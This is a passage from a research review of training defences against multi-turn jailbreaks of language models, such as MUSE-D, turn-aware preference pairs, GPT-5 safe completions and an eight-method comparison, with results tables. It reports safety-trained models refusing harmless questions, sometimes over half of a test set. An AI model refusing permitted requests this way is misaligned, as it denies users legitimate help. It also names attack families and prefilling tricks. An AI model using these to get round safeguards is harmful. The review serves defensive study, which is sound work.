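Yan and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that MUSE-D substantially reduces ASR under all of these attacks. It made PAIR almost useless against every model, but it barely weakened CodeAttack against the two smaller models and didn't weaken MultiLingual against Qwen at all. They suggest that Qwen's broader multilingual ability explains the last result. Overall, the protection was most reliable when the request stayed in ordinary prose, as in the training conversations. There are no figures for plain DPO here, so we can't tell from these results whether the earlier turns contributed anything.

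### The cost that the tests could not detect

Yan and colleagues report no significant loss on any of their four benchmarks, and most of the scores support this. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by at most 0.2 points on all three models. The largest drop on GSM8K, a mathematics test, was two points on Qwen, and plain DPO lowered Qwen's score by the same amount.

The MT-Bench results are less reassuring, because MUSE-D has the lowest score of the three versions on every model. Llama 3 8B dropped from 7.14 to 6.71. Ma and colleagues put the margin of error for a single MT-Bench score at about 0.4 points, so this could still be noise. But MT-Bench is the only one of the four benchmarks made up of conversations, and a model that has learned to give guarded replies to ordinary questions would probably lose points there first.

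Capability benchmarks cannot show over-refusal, as the results for RED QUEEN Guard already suggested. When Ma and colleagues retested MUSE-D on Qwen3 8B, training lowered the average of six capability benchmarks only from 65.0 to 64.4, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 7.2% to 20.4%. This increase is not inevitable, since false refusals fell slightly on Llama 3.1 8B, from 10.0% to 8.4%.

MUSE-D is most likely to cause needless refusals for people who ask an innocent question in the middle of a longer discussion, because the method selects that kind of turn. All of its preference pairs come from attacks, and Yan and colleagues mention no harmless conversations that would show the model when the same question deserves a full answer. Even XSTest would miss these refusals, because it contains only single questions.

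## Turn-aware pairs: helpful rewrites for risky turns, refusals for harmful ones

MUSE-D uses one rewriting instruction for all risky turns, whether or not the original reply was harmful, so an innocent question in the middle of an attack can end up paired with a refusal. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, May 2026) uses two instructions. The better reply at a latent-risk turn still answers the question but leaves out what would help a later harmful request, while the better reply at a direct-harm turn is a refusal. The researchers call their method TRACE, but Miah and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated defence, so "turn-aware pairs" is a less ambiguous label for the data.

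### What the better reply looks like

Zhida He and colleagues find the turns that matter by removing one earlier exchange from a successful attack and checking whether the attack still works. If it fails, they use a safety classifier to judge the model's original reply at that turn, and they label the turn latent-risk if the reply was harmless or direct-harm if it was harmful. The last turn of every successful attack also counts as a direct-harm turn. The researchers discard any earlier turn where the model had safely refused.

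For latent-risk turns, the instruction is to answer the current question wherever this is safe, but omit details that would make later misuse easier. Where relevant, the reply should name one or two ways someone could misuse the information, and it should say that the answer is only for legitimate purposes. It may refuse only if the current question itself warrants a refusal. For direct-harm turns, the instruction is to refuse without giving partial help, briefly explain the risk and, where appropriate, offer a safe alternative.

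In the detective novel example, the original reply to the third question confirms two alibis, which leaves one suspect. The better reply would describe what each character tells the detective without revealing whose account is true, and would mention that a list of confirmed alibis would give away the ending. The original reply to the fourth question reveals the murderer. The better reply would decline, explain that the answer would spoil the novel, and offer to discuss how the author misleads readers.

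An honest reader who has lost track of the plot still gets a useful answer to the third question. But as in MUSE-D, the rewriting instruction includes the attacker's hidden goal, which the training context omits, so the model may become more cautious with everyone. This would hurt honest users less than refusals would, though misuse warnings on ordinary answers would be tiresome. Naming possible misuses might also give an attacker ideas.

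The removal test is only an approximate guide to which turns matter, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If two earlier answers each contain what the attacker needs, the attack still succeeds when either one is removed, so the test misses both. Removing a harmless exchange can also make the last question impossible to understand, so the attack fails for a reason unrelated to risk. The test improves on MUSE-D's risk ratio in one respect, because an opening remark that contributed nothing to the attack should no longer count as dangerous.

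### A similar idea in GPT-5

The idea of a limited but useful answer is older than this dataset. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score for safety, $s$, and one for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

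$$r = h \cdot s$$

A safe partial answer with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.6, while a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.1. A reply that seriously violates the safety policy has $s = 0$, so it scores 0 however helpful it is.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completions and the other using refusals. Human reviewers compared the models' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and rated the two about equally safe.

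This is good evidence that limited answers can replace many refusals, but weaker evidence for using them at latent-risk turns, which mostly look harmless or ambiguous. In automatic grading, helpfulness rose considerably on openly malicious prompts, where the alternative was often a bare refusal, but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. The safe-completion model did, however, give fewer unsafe replies to ambiguous prompts.

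### About 7,000 pairs

He and colleagues ran their own attack on 5,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the source of XGuard-Train's harmful behaviours, and 4,464 of the attacks succeeded. They took 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 direct-harm turns from the successful attacks. At least 49% of those attacks therefore supplied no latent-risk turn, and most of the refusals come at the end of a conversation.

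Training uses the ordinary DPO loss on both kinds of pair together. The description of the method omits $\beta$, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the name of the model that wrote the preferred replies. The choice of model could matter, because Wang and colleagues got poor results with preferred replies from a stronger model.

### Results on Qwen2.5 7B

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on their pairs and, for comparison, on SafeMTData (written refusals at the first harmful turn) and on the released MUSE-D pairs. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent. The last three columns show single-message tests with DAN jailbreaks, disguised harmful WildGuard requests, and direct harmful WildGuard requests.

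| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attack | Multi-turn average | DAN | WildGuard, disguised | WildGuard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 | 62.2 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 3.9 |
| SafeMTData | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 41.8 | 9.0 |
| MUSE-D | 30.8 | 6.3 | 50.9 | 29.3 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 |
| Turn-aware pairs, direct-harm only | 17.6 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
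| Turn-aware pairs, all | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |

The researchers give the untrained average as 58.6%, but their three figures average 62.2%. The other averages are correct.

SafeMTData is the best defence against ActorAttack, the attack used to generate its conversations. The percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests, in which ActorAttack succeeded on five after training on SafeMTData and 25 after training on the full set of turn-aware pairs. But training on SafeMTData also made the model answer more of the harmful WildGuard requests than before, and the rate at which it answered direct ones more than doubled.

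A learned habit of answering opening messages probably isn't the whole reason, because the DAN jailbreaks are also opening messages and their success rate fell sharply. The harmless UltraChat conversations in the mixture may also have weakened existing refusals.

The average favours the turn-aware pairs partly because it includes the attack that generated them. This was also by far the strongest attack on the untrained model. Without it, SafeMTData averages 6.3% and the turn-aware pairs 8.8%, although that gap is only eight attacks out of 318. But dropping this attack alone would favour SafeMTData, whose own attack stays in the test. It is fairer to leave out, for each dataset, the attack that produced it:

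| Dataset | Attacks counted | Average ASR before (%) | Average ASR after (%) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData | MUSE-A, He and colleagues' attack | 69.7 | 18.9 | 73% |
| MUSE-D | ActorAttack, He and colleagues' attack | 67.5 | 40.9 | 39% |
| Turn-aware pairs, all | ActorAttack, MUSE-A | 49.4 | 8.8 | 82% |

The turn-aware pairs still perform best, with SafeMTData not far behind, so their protection extends to attacks that weren't used to create their training data. This does not show that the rewriting rules are responsible, because the datasets also differ in size and training method. SafeMTData has only 1,680 safety conversations and uses SFT, while the turn-aware set has about 7,000 pairs and uses DPO.

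The low figures for MUSE-A also need some caution. He and colleagues ran the attack with only two search iterations, although they note that it relies heavily on a long search. This left it little room to recover from a refusal, so it was probably much weaker than in the original tests by Yan and colleagues. For their own attack, He and colleagues report no test in which the attacker continued to learn against the defended model, so the 9.4% rate is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

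### How much do the latent-risk pairs add?

Adding the latent-risk pairs lowered the average success rate of the multi-turn attacks from 9.6% to 9.0%, or from 46 to 43 successes in 477 attempts. Out of 159 requests for each attack, ActorAttack had three fewer successes, the researchers' own attack had one fewer, and MUSE-A had one more. On DAN and the disguised WildGuard requests, the results seem to differ by one prompt each.

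He and colleagues attribute the 0.6-point improvement to earlier intervention, but the change is too small to show that the defence improved. They give no confidence intervals for the defence results, but in their attack experiments the 95% intervals on HarmBench requests were about 3 to 6 points either way. They also report two different success rates for ActorAttack against untrained Qwen2.5 7B, 47.2% in the defence results and 34.6% in the attack results. The settings or the judge may have differed, but a gap of more than 12 points for the same model and attack makes a 0.6-point change weak evidence.

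Even a larger difference would have been ambiguous, because leaving out the latent-risk pairs also made the dataset about a third smaller.

Training on the direct-harm pairs alone produced nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks, as plain DPO did for the Llama models in the MUSE-D experiments. MUSE-A then succeeded only twice, leaving little room for improvement. ActorAttack still succeeded 28 times, so more careful replies earlier in the conversation could have helped there.

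The comparison also doesn't test the main proposal that latent-risk turns should get a helpful answer instead of a refusal, because it only compares training with and without latent-risk pairs. Testing the proposal would require training two models on the same latent-risk turns, one with helpful rewrites and one with refusals. Even if both had the same ASR, the helpful version could be worthwhile if it answered more harmless questions.

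### Over-refusal was inferred, not measured

He and colleagues write that separating the two kinds of turn avoids "unnecessary over-refusal". Their evidence consists of three capability tests, scored here as percentages of correct answers:

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 73.3 | 86.5 | 34.2 |
| SafeMTData | 73.5 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| MUSE-D | 73.6 | 82.5 | 32.8 |
| Turn-aware pairs, direct-harm only | 73.5 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
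| Turn-aware pairs, all | 73.5 | 84.5 | 35.6 |

The full set of turn-aware pairs preserved the model's abilities best, with a real advantage over SafeMTData on GSM8K. But as with MUSE-D, capability tests are poor evidence about over-refusal. GPQA is slightly more relevant than the others because it includes graduate-level biology and chemistry questions, a few of which a very cautious model might refuse. On GPQA's main set of 448 questions, the 3.6-point gain from the latent-risk pairs would be about 16 questions, which could be chance. The researchers also do not report how many wrong answers were refusals.

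*aiXamine* (2025), a system for evaluating model safety, tests directly for over-refusal with 971 harmless prompts from the WildGuard test set. Some mention killing a computer process or ask about the history of slavery, while others put a harmless request inside a story or role play. He and colleagues used WildGuard only to measure attack success, so the model's 0.0% attack success rate on direct harmful requests could mean that it recognises them well or that it refuses anything that sounds sensitive.

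Training on this data may make the model refuse too often. The data contains no harmless conversations, and the rejected reply in every latent-risk pair is an answer that the classifier judged harmless. The researchers discarded the earlier turns where the model had safely refused, so those refusals never appear as rejected replies. The helpful rewrites probably reduce blanket refusal somewhat, but no pair rewards a full, unguarded answer.

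Miah and colleagues trained a model to make a similar distinction and did test it for over-refusal. Before each reply, the model writes out its reasoning about the conversation and decides whether to answer fully, answer with caution or decline. They first trained it with SFT on attacks and ordinary conversations, then used reinforcement learning, adding conversations about sensitive but harmless subjects and penalising the model for refusing when it should have answered. After SFT, the model fully answered 85.8% of the harmless requests in PHTest. After reinforcement learning it answered 93.0%, almost the same as the 93.2% before any safety training, while average ASR across seven multi-turn attacks fell from 29.0% to 14.5%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the added conversations from that of reinforcement learning, but it shows that a model can learn to give limited answers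 without refusing many more harmless single messages.

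## Eight defences trained on the same conversations

Most studies have changed the conversations and the training method together, so it is hard to tell which one made a model safer. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues at the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research trained six existing defences and two versions of their own on the same set of conversations. On one of the two models they tested, neither MTSA nor MUSE-D did better than plain DPO. Their method was the safest overall, but it refused about half of the harmless questions in one test.

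### The shared training set

Each attack tries to get the model to fulfil a harmful request from AdvBench, and each training request was randomly assigned to one of five attack families. These are Crescendo; foot-in-the-door, which builds up from small requests; SEMA, which uses an attacker model trained for the purpose; and Echoing and Hidden Intention Streamline, which come from an earlier study of jailbreaks written by people. The test covers about 104 of AdvBench's 520 requests, so the training set probably contains at most about 416 attacks. The rest of the training set is an equal number of harmless UltraChat conversations, matched to the attacks in form and number of turns.

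The base models are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, both small. Ma and colleagues left out SafeMTData and XGuard-Train because those are mainly datasets, and compared six methods:

- SFT on refusals and helpful answers that the base model had written itself
- plain DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies
- MTSA, which scores a reply by how the conversation ends
- MUSE-D, which adds pairs from risky earlier turns
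- X-Boundary, which changes the model's internal representations of harmful text
- SDGO, which rewards a model for replies that agree with its own judgement of what is harmful

The tests used 3,738 attack conversations from five sources, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge. The AdvBench and HarmBench tests contain new requests but the same five attack families as the training data. None of the training conversations came from the other three sources, MultiBreak, CoSafe and MHJ. However, MHJ comes from the same study as Echoing and Hidden Intention Streamline, so its tactics are not entirely new to the models.

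All the attacks are scripted, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers remain untested.

### Safety and false refusals together

The safe rate below is the average over the five sources. The XSTest and XSB columns give the share of harmless questions that the model refused. Both test sets consist of single questions that sound unsafe. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama: safe rate | Llama: XSTest | Llama: XSB | Qwen3: safe rate | Qwen3: XSTest | Qwen3: XSB |
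|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT | 75.9 | 14.0 | 45.6 | 59.9 | 17.6 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 10.4 | 34.4 | 80.2 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| SDGO | 60.6 | 11.6 | 30.9 | 47.9 | 10.0 | 15.9 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 | 84.8 | 38.4 | 53.5 |
| MUSE-D | 67.2 | 8.4 | 33.2 | 85.7 | 20.4 | 40.9 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 64.6 | 18.8 | 49.1 |

On Llama, defences that made the model safer also tended to make it refuse more harmless questions. Under each of the two defences with a safe rate above 75%, the model refused at least 45% of the XSB questions, so part of the safety probably comes from refusing more in general. But that can't explain all of it, because on Qwen3 the models trained with SFT and MUSE-D refused exactly the same share of XSB questions, and MUSE-D's safe rate was almost 26 points higher.

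Some results differ from what the original papers suggested. *X-Boundary* reported the lowest over-refusal rate among the defences it compared, but here X-Boundary has one of the highest XSB rates on both models. *SDGO* (2025) reported better protection without a loss of helpfulness, but here SDGO hardly changed either model. Neither written refusals nor preference pairs were safer on both models. SFT was 6.5 points safer than DPO on Llama but about 20 points less safe on Qwen3.

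### Do future rewards and risky turns beat plain DPO?

*MTSA* claimed that its method clearly outperformed DPO, and Yan and colleagues reported that MUSE-D lowered attack success by up to 24 points more than DPO did. Neither advantage appears on Llama 3.1 8B. The safe rates of DPO and MTSA differ by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points on each, and MUSE-D's rate is about two points lower. Changing the judge makes little difference. In averages calculated from the results for each of five other judges, DPO and MTSA are within one point of each other, and MUSE-D is one to three points behind.

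On Qwen3 8B, MTSA did better than DPO by 4.6 points and MUSE-D by 5.5. Both gaps exceed the margins of error, and both methods also scored higher than DPO under every other judge. About three quarters of MTSA's lead comes from MHJ, where its safe rate was 70.9% and DPO's was 53.6%. But MTSA's refusal rate was also higher than DPO's, by 14 points on the XSB questions and 12 points on the safe XSTest questions, so it may have resisted more attacks mostly because it refused more often in general. The evidence for MUSE-D is stronger, because its lead is spread over four of the five sources and it falsely refused about as often as DPO.

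The comparison does not test MTSA or MUSE-D in full. MTSA trains its attacker between rounds, but here the attacks are fixed, so the results reflect how MTSA scores and trains on replies more than its changing attacker. MUSE-D estimates risk with a tree search through many possible conversations, but Ma and colleagues instead applied its released rules to their own conversations. The margins of error reflect only the choice of test conversations, and retraining with a different random seed could have changed the results by more.

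### The settings that did not carry over to Qwen3

Even the lead on Qwen3 depends on choices that Ma and colleagues made while repairing the baselines. With the settings that had worked on Llama, DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary all left Qwen3 performing like the untrained model, and each needed at least one change:

| Method | Problem on Qwen3 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | the updates were far too small | a higher learning rate and eight passes over the data |
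| MUSE-D | only 32% of the preferred replies were refusals | a different set of pairs, with 89% refusals |
| MTSA | the target gap between the two replies was too small | a target about 350 times as large |
| X-Boundary | one part of the loss outweighed the other, and some harmless examples were missing | a rescaled loss and the missing examples |

These changes make the methods harder to tell apart. MTSA's loss differs from DPO's because it aims for a particular gap in log-probability and stops widening the gap once it gets there. Ma and colleagues first rescaled the scores, which put the target near 1. Returning to the original scale put it near 350, about the same gap that DPO produces on the same pairs. A gap of 350 multiplies the odds of the better reply by $e^{350}$, or about $10^{152}$. The change per token is much smaller because replies contain hundreds of tokens, but a target this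 large hardly limits training. The version of MTSA that worked on Qwen3 was therefore closer to DPO than one would expect from its formula.

The version of MUSE-D that worked was the one with mostly refusals, which suggests that its protection came more from learning to refuse than from learning to give careful answers at risky turns.

The same repairs cast doubt on the Llama results. Ma and colleagues write that the published settings transferred directly to Llama, but DPO raised the safe rate there by only 9.5 points, compared with 34.1 points on Qwen3 after retuning. The share of XSB questions refused also rose much less, by 4.4 points instead of 23.8. DPO, MTSA and MUSE-D may have scored about the same on Llama because none of them changed the model much. Running DPO on Llama with the Qwen3 settings would have been an easy way to check this.

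This sensitivity is common with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) describes earlier work in which plain LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate matched or beat most of the variants meant to improve on it. Similarly, a new defence can appear to beat DPO because its developers tuned only their own method.

Ma and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the repairs, but a comparison run by the developers of one method is rarely fair to every method. Their own method already used the learning rate that DPO needed on Qwen3. They list no repair for SDGO, which stayed within two points of the untrained model on both. X-Boundary may also have suffered from the retraining. On Llama 3.1 8B, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that the public version of X-Boundary lowered attack success from 62.1% to 18.1% on the MultiBreak test, judged by Llama Guard. In the shared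 comparison, judged by Llama Guard 3, the retrained version lowered it only from 41.8% to 27.7% on the MultiBreak conversations. The test samples may differ, so this only weakly suggests that the shared data was a poor fit for X-Boundary.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The new method builds on shallow alignment, the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with models that had received no safety training. One of them, the base version of Llama 2 7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so those opening words were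 usually enough to make it refuse.

The reverse also holds. When Qi and colleagues started a safety-trained model's reply with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They suggest this happens because people who write training examples never begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for continuing a harmful opening, because it almost never produces one.

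*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains the same pattern mathematically for SFT and DPO. Under its assumptions, training mostly changes the model's predictions for the early tokens of a reply, and its later predictions stay close to the original model's. Training on whole conversations doesn't automatically solve this, because the model may still learn only a different opening for the last reply.

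Qi and colleagues propose deepening alignment by training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Ma and colleagues instead accept that the opening determines the rest of the reply, and train the model to use the opening for an explicit decision.

### Writing a decision before the reply

A system prompt tells the model to write two lines before each reply. In the first, it assesses what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. In the second, it writes whether it will comply or refuse. In the detective novel example, the reading assistant would note at the fourth question that the reader is trying to learn the murderer's name, write that it will refuse, and then politely decline. Because the model writes its decision before the reply, every word of the reply depends on that decision.

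Training uses GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same context. The model answers every turn of the scripted conversation, but only the last turn earns a reward. Since each conversation comes from a request that is known to be harmful or harmless, a simple rule can check the decision:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = g \text{ and } a \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

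Here $d$ is the decision the model wrote at the last turn, $g$ is the correct one, $a$ is the reply that follows, and $\emptyset$ means an empty reply. Without the second condition, the model could get the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else.

The model makes 16 attempts at each conversation. If 12 of them reach the correct decision, the average reward is 0.75. The correct attempts are 0.25 above average and become more likely, while the other four are 0.75 below it and become less likely. If all 16 reach the same decision, the model has no difference to learn from, which is why the researchers needed such a large group. They also limited the length of each reply. Without this limit, the model learned to use up its length allowance on long answers to the easy early questions and never reached the hard one.

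The rule may increase false refusals because it bases the correct decision on the original request rather than the last message. Suppose the model has already declined to discuss alibis, and the next scripted question is what happens to "the remaining one". Answering would no longer advance the original request, but the rule still rewards only a refusal. The model may therefore learn to refuse vague but harmless follow-up questions.

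In a second version, the reward comes from HarmBench-13B, a classifier for harmful replies, which judges the final reply. This version also allows the third decision, redirecting the user safely, which the simple rule can't score.

### How much safer, and at what price

Ma and colleagues tested each version twice, first with only the system prompt and then after training. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10 for answers in short conversations.

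| Model | Version | Safe rate | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | original model | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 |
| | prompt with two decisions | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 | 5.61 |
| | the same, trained with the rule | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 | 5.86 |
| | prompt with three decisions | 60.5 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 5.81 |
| | the same, trained with the classifier | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 5.21 |
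| Qwen3 8B | original model | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 |
| | prompt with two decisions | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 | 7.33 |
| | the same, trained with the rule | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 7.36 |
| | prompt with three decisions | 71.1 | 10.0 | 39.7 | 7.20 |
| | the same, trained with the classifier | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 | 6.96 |

The best trained version on each model was clearly safer on average than any of the six existing defences. On Qwen3, the classifier version was only about as good as MUSE-D, with a similar rate of false refusals. Ma and colleagues say the two should count as comparable.

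The researchers attribute the differences between methods to the training objective, because all the methods used the same data. But the new versions also have a system prompt that the six other defences lack. On Qwen3, this prompt raised the safe rate from 46.1% to about 71% without any training, which is more than half of the new versions' improvement and a better result than SFT or X-Boundary achieved. Nobody tested DPO or MUSE-D with the same prompt, so it is unclear how much of the new versions' lead comes from training.

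The prompt also causes much of the harm to helpfulness. On Qwen3, it more than doubled XSB refusals before training began. Training with the rule then raised them to 56.8%, while training with the classifier added only three points and still made the model 16.5 points safer. The classifier version, which had the option to redirect, therefore achieved one of the best trade-offs in the study. On Llama, however, it refused half of the XSB questions and lost a point on MT-Bench.

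Ma and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as modest, which is hard to accept for a model that went from refusing one harmless XSB question in six to refusing more than half. In their appendix, they do call the increase "a real cost rather than noise", but most of it is missing from their chart of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The chart measures helpfulness as the average of XSTest compliance and the MT-Bench score, rescaled to 100, and leaves out XSB. By that measure, the rule version on Qwen3 scores 73.6, not far below the original model's 76.8. With XSB in place of XSTest, the scores would be 58.4 and 72.6.

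Refusal rates depend on how refusals are counted. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which introduced XSB, found that the original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 91.6% of the benchmark's safe questions, whereas Ma and colleagues report that it refused 30%. The increases in refusal after training are more reliable than the rates themselves because refusals were counted the same way before and after.

General ability hardly changed under any of the defences, but the six tests could not have detected much of this damage. They present questions as plain text to complete, outside the chat format, so the system prompt never applies and a tendency to refuse in conversation is unlikely to show up.

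### The decision matters more than the assessment

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on Llama to find out which ones matter. Removing the decision line did the most damage. Safety fell on every test, and the trained model did worse than the original on the human-written attacks in MHJ, even though it still wrote an assessment before each reply. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but made the model refuse more harmless questions. The assessment seems mainly to help the model tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

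Another experiment changed the decision directly by replacing the model's own lines at the last turn of 104 attacks, so that the model wrote only the reply. When the inserted decision was a refusal, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. Inserting a decision to comply made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained ones stayed much safer than their untrained counterparts. The decision therefore affects the reply, but training must also have made the replies themselves more cautious.

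Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give another reason to doubt that written reasoning contributes much to safety. They studied four models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3 8B. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, could predict whether the model would refuse with up to 88% accuracy. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. They also tested several defences meant to encourage deliberation and found that training mostly made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The increase in false refusals on Qwen3 fits this pattern.

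The assessment still has some use. Ma and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the model's predictions at each token and found changes throughout the assessment, with the largest around the decision. In the study by Ri and colleagues, the models also produced their own reasoning, without a rule that rewarded the right decision at the end.

Spreading the reward over every turn made the model less safe and gave it the lowest rate of false refusals in these experiments. This supports the choice to train on the direct-harm turn alone, but it only partly tests the case for training on earlier turns. The variant divided one final score among the turns, whereas MUSE-D and the turn-aware pairs supply a specific better reply for each risky turn.

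### Six judges, different answers

The ranking of the existing defences depends heavily on the judge. Ma and colleagues had five more judges score the same replies and report that the order of the methods stayed essentially the same, which is true of their own rule version but not of X-Boundary. The rule version came first or second on Qwen3 in all 25 combinations of judge and test. On Llama's AdvBench conversations, however, gpt-5-mini rated 97.9% of X-Boundary's replies safe, while Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, rated only 36.8% safe. Averaged over all five tests, X-Boundary is the best of the six existing defences by gpt-5-mini's ratings, but slightly worse than the model with no added training by Qwen3Guard's.

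One cause may be that X-Boundary works by disrupting harmful answers. If a reply begins to comply and then becomes incoherent, a judge that checks whether the user got what they wanted could rate it safe, while one that checks for harmful content could rate it unsafe.

All five additional judges also rated the untrained Llama safer on AdvBench than the versions trained with DPO, MTSA or MUSE-D, often by more than ten points. The researchers do not explain this odd result. It is unlikely that all three defences made the model worse, since they improved it on nearly every other test. SDGO, which left the model almost unchanged elsewhere, shows the same drop. The figures for the untrained model may therefore come from a different set of replies.

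One of the five judges, HarmBench-13B, supplied the reward for the classifier version, so its scores for that version are not independent evidence. The table of results nevertheless describes all five as held out from training.

Even if judges agreed, they could all be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including HarmBench-13B and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The task was unusually hard because the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The attacks were also not gradual. Judges should do better on plain refusals, but close comparisons, such as the five-point gap between MUSE-D and DPO on Qwen3, depend on doubtful replies like those in the sample.

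### More harmless data, or different harmless data?

Ma and colleagues also varied the ratio of attacks to harmless conversations in Llama's training data. Safety against automated attacks was close to its maximum at every ratio. A larger share of attacks made the model more resistant to the human-written ones in MHJ, but sharply increased false refusals and lowered the quality of its answers. A larger share of harmless conversations reduced false refusals only slightly, so the researchers kept equal amounts of each.

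The second result suggests that the amount of harmless data was not the main problem. UltraChat conversations are mostly about everyday subjects, and a model can answer all of them correctly while refusing anything that sounds dangerous, so training on more of them is unlikely to change its behaviour much. XSB tests models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the training data hardly covers.

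Miah and colleagues, whose model also writes an assessment and a decision before each reply, chose their harmless data differently. They used 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 about sensitive but harmless subjects. To build the 600, they took questions that a model should answer but might refuse, and wrote as many as three earlier turns that gradually lead up to each question, as an attack would. They also labelled every turn separately, so the early turns of an attack could serve as examples of questions to answer.

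The resulting Llama 3.1 8B was much safer against live attacks, yet it fully answered 93.6% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 92.8% before training. In the shared comparison, the two new defences on the same base model refused over 20% of those questions. The sensitive conversations can't explain the whole difference, because Miah and colleagues' model already answered 94.4% after SFT, before they added any. Labelling each turn, or allowing a cautious answer as a third option, may have mattered as much. Miah and colleagues also applied the same training to Qwen3 8B and lowered average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%. They reported false refusals only for Llama, so it is unknown whether their approach would have prevented the large increase in false refusals that Ma and colleagues saw on Qwen3.

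## Whether the learned refusal holds against new kinds of escalation

Training on an attack usually protects a model well against more of the same attack. Once people use the model, it will also meet conversations unlike those in its training data. They can be new in four ways:

- The topic is new. A reader goes through a familiar series of questions to find out who stole the necklace, not who committed the murder.
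- The wording is new. The reader pursues the murderer by the usual steps but phrases every question differently.
- The attack family is new. The training data contained only questions that narrow down the suspects, and the reader asks the assistant to act out the last chapter as a play.
- The attacker adapts. The reader notices which questions the assistant refuses and changes course.

Adaptation is a matter of degree. Most automated attacks only fit the next message to the last reply, while a determined person can spend days learning where one particular model is weak. The original tests of the datasets and methods covered the four kinds unevenly:

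| Data or method | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|
| RED QUEEN Guard | the harmful act, within the same scripts |
| SafeMTData | topics and wording, with the same attack |
| XGuard-Train | topics, wording and one other attack family |
| MTSA | two other families, and an attacker that responds to each reply |
| MUSE-D | topics, two other families, and a live search against the trained model |
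| Turn-aware pairs | two other families, and a shortened live search |
| Shared comparison of eight defences | topics and three outside test sets, all scripted |

XGuard-Train, MTSA, MUSE-D and the turn-aware pairs were each tested on one or two unfamiliar attack families, and ActorAttack was one of them in every case. Much of the evidence on new families therefore comes from a single attack published in 2024.

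The learned refusal seems to hold best against new topics. In the shared comparison by Ma and colleagues, the gains were about as large on HarmBench as on new requests from AdvBench, the source of the training topics. On Qwen3 8B, DPO raised the safe rate by 31 points on AdvBench and 34 on HarmBench, and MUSE-D raised it by 38 points on both. It is harder to judge how well the refusal holds against new families of attack, because the results are mixed. MTSA cut the success of two unfamiliar attacks by roughly two thirds, but in the cross-test of SafeMTData and XGuard-Train, each dataset protected best against its own attack.

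### Attacks written by people

A human attacker can combine new wording, new tactics and adaptation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes per attempt. An attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and GPT-4o agreed that it had worked.

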